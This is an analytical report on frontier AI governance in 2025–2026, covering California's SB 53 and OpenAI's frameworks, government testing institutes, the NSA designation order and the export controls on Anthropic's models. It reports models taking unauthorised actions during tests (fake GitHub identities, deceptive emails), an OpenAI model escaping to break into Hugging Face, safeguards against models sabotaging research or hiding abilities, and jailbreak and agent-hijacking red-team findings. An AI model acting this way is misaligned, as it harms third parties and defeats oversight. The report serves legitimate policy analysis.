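The Act's timetable has given companies time to prepare. Duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to investigate and fine were to start a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, but did not propose changing these dates. The enforcement powers have been in place for only four months, which is too short a time to judge whether the AI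 Office has the staff or the will to overrule a large developer.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 had its first public test within six weeks of taking effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model to pass all of OpenAI's internal thresholds on three hacking tests: contest puzzles, attacks on web applications, and complete attacks on a simulated network. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company took the precaution of treating the model's hacking ability as High.

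The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that this designation triggered a further duty. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against a highly capable hacking model acting against OpenAI itself, for example by sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group said OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken SB 53.

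OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said it meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and said that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that High hacking ability alone was enough.

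The interpretation matters because OpenAI would have had trouble meeting the stricter rule. The company acknowledged in its system card that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's actions only after they happened, would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal use.

OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It assumed that the model had crossed the hacking threshold because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model had not crossed the autonomy threshold, while admitting that it had no robust test and relied on substitutes. If it had taken the same precaution for autonomy, the safeguards would have been necessary even under its own reading. The system card contained some evidence for doing so, since CAISI, the US government's testing institute, had found the model still making progress on difficult hacking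 tasks after tens of hours. That persistence makes it harder to defend a confident "no" on autonomy, although working on a technical problem is different from carrying out a long plan against one's developer.

The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This seems right, because the public could rely only on what OpenAI had written, and OpenAI explained its narrower meaning in the document that accompanied the model. OpenAI promised to make that meaning explicit in a later version of the framework but had not published one by September 2026.

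A court would have to decide what the rule meant before deciding whether OpenAI had broken it. In contract cases, judges often read an unclear clause against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for safety frameworks. Nolan reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars. The law allows at most $1 million per violation, so the court would have to find several violations to reach a total that high.

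The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Seven months later, Not For Private Gain still described the breach only as something "some have claimed". Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Hugging Face break-in had led experts to ask again whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguards in place.

Officials have responded to that break-in by using more general powers. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. California later sued OpenAI under its unfair-practices and nuisance laws, seeking an injunction, a court order that could restrict what the company does. Old laws that don't mention frontier models may therefore give the state more power to stop OpenAI than SB 53 does, though only after something has gone wrong.

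### OpenAI's framework for regulators

On 28 May 2026, less than four months after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary policy. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project had treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, and OpenAI's reported reply contested only what that framework meant.

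| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No longer a category that triggers safeguards | Included, but with no defined tiers yet |
| A model with the highest level of hacking ability | Halt development until safeguards are specified | No deployment unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
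| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered "in some cases" |
| Outside experts | Brought in when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | OpenAI "may" seek their input |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework, which California can enforce, a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. That is a fair description of its requirements for OpenAI's most dangerous models. The two frameworks describe the highest level of hacking ability in nearly identical terms, but only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development. So even if the smaller-scale training that OpenAI continued in August broke the Preparedness Framework, it probably did not break the newer one.

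The change would also weaken a complaint like the Midas Project's. The Frontier Governance Framework has no rule that High hacking ability triggers safeguards in case the model acts against OpenAI, so a watchdog would have to argue that OpenAI had mishandled internal risk more generally or had made a misleading statement about its voluntary policy.

In other respects the legal document is broader. It covers much smaller disasters because California's definition starts at 50 deaths. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, but a year later the legal document put manipulation back on the list of dangers because the EU code requires signatories to assess it. So far this has had little effect on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will usually work better than testing beforehand.

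The document also makes the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary new overseers of systemic risk for EU purposes. The subsidiary is responsible for complying with the EU code. Material changes go to the directors and to the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI promises to publish each change with its reasons within 30 days. But the document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release.

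### Whether penalties lead companies to promise less

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. OpenAI's two frameworks are consistent with this, and the timing makes it plausible. But the law required OpenAI to have a framework covering particular subjects, and a company could reasonably write a separate document to meet that requirement. OpenAI presented the new framework as applying the relevant parts of its approach to specific legal obligations. One company's example cannot show which motive mattered more.

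The size of the fines makes a simple financial explanation unlikely. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that it will break a particular promise in a given year, and a 50% chance that California would then sue and win the maximum. The expected fine is

0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million = $50,000.

A large developer would hardly rewrite its safety policy to avoid a trivial fine. It may care much more about a lawsuit that exposes internal messages, a court's finding that it broke a safety promise, or the use of that finding in other cases. For these reasons, lawyers will often advise a client to replace "will" with "may" in the policy.

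Fines this small also do little to make companies keep the promises that remain. Suppose, using invented figures, that Heron's developer has annual revenue of $30 billion and would lose $50 million by delaying the release to finish its filters. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, so the company would save money by releasing Heron and paying the fine. The EU's maximum would be $900 million, so even a 6% chance of paying it would make the delay worthwhile.

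Competition may also explain the weaker promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, but cited rival developers' behaviour as its reason. Companies were also loosening their frameworks before the law existed. In April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53, OpenAI added its clause about relaxing safeguards in response to a rival.

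A company gains less from a weak promise if the law sets some of the requirements. In the EU, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies whatever a company has written, so a vague framework could be evidence of a breach. The code generally requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators, and the word "may" in OpenAI's framework does not release it from that commitment. In the American states, by contrast, removing a specific promise usually removes the legal duty that came with it. A bill that the New York State Senate (2026) sent to committee in May would narrow this gap by having the state's new office set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028.

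## Government testing institutes and the classified US designation

The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models before release, but neither can block a release. In June 2026 President Trump gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, the authority to determine which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their hacking ability. Developers can still release these models.

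### Two institutes that test but do not decide

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute in November 2023. It had about 100 staff and £360 million of government money by May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Staff below the most senior level can earn up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining.

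CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. That puts the British budget at about $80 million a year, so the £360 million presumably covers several years.

The British institute studies cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people. One of its hacking tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Its red team also tries to get past each model's safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system tested, but the effort needed to find them varied. For some kinds of request, experts had to work 40 times as hard on one model as on another released six months earlier.

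CAISI runs unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and assesses foreign models. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is a page about the center, under its new name, on the website of its parent agency, NIST. The page also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments among the center's duties. An agency that promotes an industry abroad may find it awkward to publish bad news about that industry's products.

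Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Other developers joined later. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House was still pressing Meta to sign.

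The time available for testing varies by company and model. OpenAI worked with the British institute for about three months in 2025. In April 2026 the institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, six days after Anthropic announced it. The New York Times found that the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their top models, so they may know much more about how a model behaves than about how it was made.

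### Findings that changed OpenAI's safeguards

When either institute finds a problem, it tells the company, which decides what to do. The best-documented example is in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). From May 2025 the British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI supplied prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so the testers could examine others separately.

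The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards on a range of forbidden questions. They attacked the system repeatedly, and OpenAI strengthened it between attacks. The two sides met roughly every week until after GPT-5's release in August. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which described ways to get harmful material into or out of the system without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed these gaps, corrected how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its filters.

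Towards the end of testing, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost access to their account before finding one.

CAISI discovered two security weaknesses in ChatGPT agent that at first looked useless to an attacker. Its experts then combined them with a hijacking attack, which feeds hostile instructions to an AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. CAISI had early access to the agent but appears to have found the weaknesses only after the release.

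This account comes from OpenAI, which had reason to present the work as a success, but it describes specific failures and fixes. The institutes supplied much better evidence for judging the safeguards, while OpenAI still made the judgment.

A 2026 case shows the limits of this arrangement. The British institute found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious hacking query OpenAI had provided. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute could only report the problem, whereas a regulator with the power to approve releases could have insisted on a working copy before approving this one.

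Government testers can also cause the harm they are looking for. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the British institute's hacking tests. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. The institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring.

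### CAISI's independence

In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISI and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI's work has also become harder for the public to see. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) relays a report that the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments. In August, members of Congress began asking why publication had stopped. The halt may have been incomplete, because NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June.

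Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that in October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money and influence. Both could happen, and without published reports outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had softened a finding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding.

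### What Executive Order 14409 does

By the spring of 2026, Mythos had made AI hacking an urgent matter in Washington. An early draft of the executive order would have given the government 90 days with a new model. Trump rejected it hours before the planned signing in May, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version that allowed 30 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

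The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The relevant part, section 3, sets up this procedure:

1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, lead the development of a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability.
2. **Determination.** The NSA director decides what counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other representatives of the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department.
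3. **Access.** Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
4. **Partners.** Developers and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The order therefore moves only two of the four decisions about a model to the government.

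| Decision | Who holds it under the order |
|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | The NSA director, with the classified benchmark |
| Threshold determination | The NSA director, after consulting the named officials |
| Safeguard judgment | The order assigns this to nobody, so it stays with the developer |
| Acting on the result | The developer, which can decline to give access and can release the model |

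The order is ambiguous about what the NSA director decides. It tells officials to "determine the threshold" for designation and then gives "such a determination" to the director, which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to particular models, or both. WSGR Data Advisor, the blog of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, interprets the order as letting the director decide about each model.

The order also covers only the danger of hacking. Heron's developer is worried about help with biological weapons, but even a trial showing that Heron gives dangerous help would not make it a covered frontier model unless it was also highly capable at hacking. CAISI tests for biological dangers, but the NSA director does not have to consult the Commerce Department on the determination. The order mentions NIST only as an agency to consult while others design the system.

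### The unpublished framework

Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the White House announced on 3 August that they had met the deadline. The next day it reviewed the framework with a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported that there were no plans to publish it. Companies had seen an earlier draft and sent back changes, but at the meeting they could not scan or photograph the final text. Axios found in September that those involved were essentially relying on memory.

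The public knows about the framework through people at or near the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as a closed model (one that outsiders cannot download) that has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If this account is right, the second term could cover risks beyond hacking, although the order does not.

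Companies would keep a model in a high-security environment during the review, log everyone who used it and limit their own employees' access. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

The framework leaves out models that anyone can download. That spares smaller American developers some paperwork, but Nolan found that some of them fear customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval. The framework also leaves out the downloadable Chinese models that worry US officials most. The omission may matter less than critics suggest, since the US government cannot delay a release in China and can test a downloadable model as soon as it appears. It matters more if an American company plans to publish the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can take them back.

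Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that in September people on both the left and the right called for the framework to be published. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

Little is known about how the classified designation is used. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models" and described many conversations with developers. He did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had handed over an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. In September, companies still had questions about how to approach the government and who would review their models.

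The clearest example of government influence came before the framework was finished. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved the wider release about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and argues that they made the system voluntary in name only. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI placed the model below its highest hacking threshold and judged the safeguards sufficient. The government wanted more caution than the company's own rules required, but the public has seen neither an NSA determination nor the reasons for the request.

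Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline. OpenAI may have agreed with the government about GPT-5.6, or it may have expected similar treatment if it refused. A request is harder to refuse than the order's wording suggests when the official making it has just punished a competitor.

### The case for secrecy and for the NSA

A public hacking test soon loses its value because models may see the answers in training, as Astra might have. A detailed public benchmark might also show foreign governments which kinds of attack American officials fear most. Tests based on unpatched flaws would be dangerous to publish.

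The NSA is a natural place to keep such tests. Its staff break into and defend computer networks, and they can compare a model's attacks with methods that private evaluators have no clearance to know about. The agency also earns nothing from a model's release. De Mooy, who criticises the framework, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses.

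But the NSA has interests of its own. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency is already experimenting with versions of Mythos, both to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of countries such as China and Russia. Under the cut-off rule, the agency has reason to designate models on weak evidence, because a false alarm does it very little harm and may give it early use of a valuable tool. This bias does limited damage as long as a designation leads only to a voluntary 30-day review, but it does more if other officials attach penalties to the label.

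### No public standard and no appeal

The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model is covered without learning why. De Mooy answers the argument for secrecy with the example of export controls. For decades the US government has published thresholds, such as encryption key length or computer hardware speed, so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its own assessment methods classified.

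The same split would let the government protect its test questions without hiding the threshold. It could announce, for instance, that it will designate any model able to break into a well-defended network without human help, but keep the test networks secret. Developers would know the threshold, and a rival could learn little from it beyond what OpenAI has already published in its Critical threshold.

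A developer that disagrees with a designation has few options. The order creates no appeal procedure and states that it gives no one a right enforceable in court against the government. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers conclude that a company would have limited ability to challenge the decision because the record is classified and there is no defined standard. De Mooy wants written reasons, redacted where necessary, and an appeal to a different government authority. She would also let a company go ahead when the review period ends unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it.

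In a post quoted by Breaking Defense, Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objects that the program is voluntary but developers "can't decline the label." This is true on paper, and it matters because the label could have consequences outside the order. Wilson Sonsini considers a covered model a strong candidate for export controls, which the order's promise about licensing does not mention.

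In practice the objection applies mainly to models the NSA can already use. The agency can test a public model without its developer's help, but it can hardly benchmark one that exists only on the developer's computers. A company can often keep an unreleased model from being designated by not showing it to the government, which creates a different problem.

Others object to the choice of agency. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who has proposed a rival system, wants a civilian agency that the public can question. This criticism is stronger for setting the threshold, which involves deciding how much danger the public should accept, than for running the tests, where the NSA's expertise matters more. A civilian body could publish the threshold and hear appeals while the NSA measured models against it, but the order gives both jobs to the same agency.

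### Models used only inside companies

AI companies often use their best models long before the public hears of them. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026, models available only to companies' own staff were about two months ahead of public ones. The institute, a think tank sympathetic to the Trump administration, warns that such models could fall entirely outside the new system.

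The order counts its 30 days back from a planned release to trusted partners. If a company's staff start using a new model on 1 January and the company plans to share it with partners on 1 May, the government's access would begin on 1 April at the earliest, after 90 days of internal use. If the company never planned to share the model, the period would never begin. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, and the think tank believes that the government has no view into its work.

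The order does let developers ask whether a model "under development" is covered, but it is unclear whether that involves any testing. The request for models close to release suggests that officials did not want early versions. That makes sense if they cared mostly about public use, because a finished model comes with its final safeguards. But someone can steal a model that only employees use, an employee can misuse it, or it can escape by itself, as OpenAI's unreleased research model did when it broke into Hugging Face.

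The reported limits on employees' access address some of this danger, but only after a company has submitted a model. They may also discourage submission, because a company that takes part loses some use of its best model for up to 30 days and could avoid that loss by keeping the model to itself.

America First Policy Institute offers three remedies:

- **Reinterpret the framework.** Officials could ask for access as soon as a model equals or beats the company's best existing model on the classified benchmark. This needs no new law, but companies could still refuse.
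- **Require access.** The president could make leading companies submit models that are covered or likely to be. This would close most of the gap, but it would need a firm legal basis. Just Security argues that the administration could not have imposed mandatory preclearance without authority from a statute, and a duty to hand over models might face a similar challenge.
- **Require reports.** Companies could tell the government every month what their best internal models can do, how much computing power they devote to them and what security weaknesses they have found. The think tank would accept a voluntary version.

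Regular reports look like the easiest place to start. The Biden administration set a precedent when it used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry, to require information from AI developers. Reports would also avoid giving government systems access to copies of every company's best model, an arrangement that the Congressional Research Service warns could attract attackers.

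But they would leave the government dependent on the company's own tests, so a company that underestimated its model would pass the mistake on to officials. Officials could reduce that risk by asking for access whenever a report showed a large jump in hacking ability. Comparing each model only with the company's previous best, as the first remedy does, would produce many false alarms at weaker developers, whose best model may be well behind those already on sale. Setting a fixed threshold of ability would avoid this, and developers could apply it themselves if the government published it.

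## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

Executive Order 14409 left the decision to release a model with its developer. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a different law to override Anthropic's decision to release a powerful new model. Anthropic had judged that its safeguards made the model fit for public use, but senior officials disagreed. By the end of that day, no customer anywhere could use the model.

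### From release to shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer networks. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and its filters passed risky questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

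Accounts differ on the government's part in the launch. A person close to Anthropic said that officials had tested Fable and approved its release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had given several notices of the release and the government had not objected. Even explicit approval would have given Anthropic little protection, because no law made such approval binding.

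That week, researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's filters. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon told Anthropic first. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about other developers' models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from exaggerating the flaw.

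Officials already distrusted Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had also extended access to an earlier Mythos model to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 the administration had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release.

Senior officials met at the White House on the morning of 12 June. They had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", according to Cai and Haslett's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls and argued that the bypass was narrow and did not give access to the model's full abilities.

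Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. The formal order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm. Both models were offline by about 10 pm.

### How an export licence worked as a recall

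Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually needs. Commerce has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains.

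*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two powers Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

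Under the department's rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's offices as well as a customer in Toronto. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it gave a foreign national access. It switched the models off for everyone, including Americans whom the order did not cover.

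Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal. Commerce had no power to recall an AI model, but it could impose a licence requirement that the company had no practical way to comply with.

### Whether using a model is an export

The order treats a person abroad who sends Fable a question as receiving an export, but that person gets only an answer. The weights and source code stay on the developer's servers. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department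 lacked this power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that access might gradually give away the technology, because a foreign developer could put huge numbers of questions to Fable and train its own model on the answers. The essay finds this weak because Commerce does not treat giving a foreign national in the United States the machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

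Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use an item that is already controlled, such as software for cyberattacks. That might support a ban on dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted two entire models, which also help people write essays and fix spreadsheets.

Another problem is that the order applied to every foreign national, including citizens of close allies, while the military intelligence rule concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence supports some fear of foreign military misuse, but calls a worldwide requirement on this basis unprecedented.

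Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a court to cancel the order. The case was pending when Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

### The new safeguard and the terms of release

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA found the company's changes inadequate, so it made more, and agency heads gradually approved them. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

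The main technical change was a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors conversations and blocks some of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in over 99% of cases, the classifier stops the technique that Amazon found. Anthropic expects the answers in the remaining cases to be too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also increases the number of harmless programming requests that are blocked.

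The 99% figure measures protection against one known technique, so it is weak evidence of protection against unreported ones. Anthropic also writes that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the official's account, though safeguards can be strong overall and still miss one technique that the government wants blocked. Neither account comes from CAISI itself.

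In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw Lutnick's letter, report that Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power to help test them.

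| Judgment | Who made it | What is publicly known about the basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fable's safeguards were good enough for release | Anthropic | Thousands of hours of testing, some of it by governments |
| The safeguards had a flaw | Amazon's researchers | Their report, which Anthropic and officials saw |
| The flaw justified taking the models offline | Senior officials, with Lutnick acting at Trump's direction | Amazon's report, the NSA's view of it and unpublished government tests |
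| Anthropic's first changes were inadequate | CAISI and the NSA | An unnamed official's account |
| The final safeguards were good enough | Agency heads, with Lutnick withdrawing the controls | CAISI's tests, as Anthropic describes them |

### Whether the intervention was justified

Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from repeating Amazon's work on other models. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

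Outside security experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders would ask. More than 80 security executives and specialists signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

The government replied that other models did not pose the same threat, since none had reached the level of Mythos. This argument has some merit. Amazon's results show what its researchers obtained in a few days, and a more persistent attacker might have obtained more. The same gap in a weaker model's filters would expose less because the model is less capable.

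Anthropic responds that it set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests so that a small failure would let only those through. It thinks Amazon's technique did no more than that. The public evidence supports Anthropic on the answers Amazon obtained, but it can't show what else the technique might have produced.

A flaw in Fable's filters also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had a version with fewer safeguards. Concern about foreign access explains this better. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. If so, a better filter on Fable could address only part of the government's concern.

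The length of the shutdown matters too. Suppose, using invented figures, that each day offline costs society $100 million and that leaving a dangerous bypass open would cost $20 billion. By the cut-off rule, a three-day suspension makes sense if the chance that the bypass is dangerous exceeds

0.3 / (0.3 + 20) ≈ 1.5%.

For an 18-day suspension, the cut-off is 1.8/21.8, or about 8.3%. Officials who had just read a warning from one of Anthropic's largest investors could reasonably have thought the chance was above 1.5%. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export lawyer argues for such a pause, in which the government stops access first and judges the technical merits later. After other models reproduced Amazon's results, keeping Fable offline for another two weeks needed stronger evidence, and the government has published none.

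### Whether the procedure was sound

The government acted about a day after Jassy's call, much faster than it could have through a court or a new regulation. But it gave Anthropic only verbal evidence before the shutdown. The company had to guess that Amazon's report was the basis for the order, and Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. A developer that does not know what the government has found cannot easily fix the problem or show that the finding is wrong.

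Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said that CAISI does such assessments, but it is unclear how much testing anyone in government had finished before Lutnick sent the letter. Kessler confirmed that the order had no formal interagency review and said it did not need one. Officials from several agencies took part in the calls, but a formal review would have required the State, Defense and Energy departments to examine the case before the order took effect.

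Four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked Lutnick on 18 June for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether the department had judged every model by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). With a published standard, they would already have had most of these answers.

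It would also have helped people judge whether officials were punishing a company they disliked. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic, while a White House official called that dispute completely unrelated. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that people familiar with the administration's thinking blamed Anthropic's dismissive response to the warning, and one suggested that the solution might simply be a change of attitude. Anthropic may have handled the calls badly, but its tone did not affect how dangerous Fable was.

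In its statement on the shutdown, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that this order met none of those conditions.

### Whether it could work for several companies

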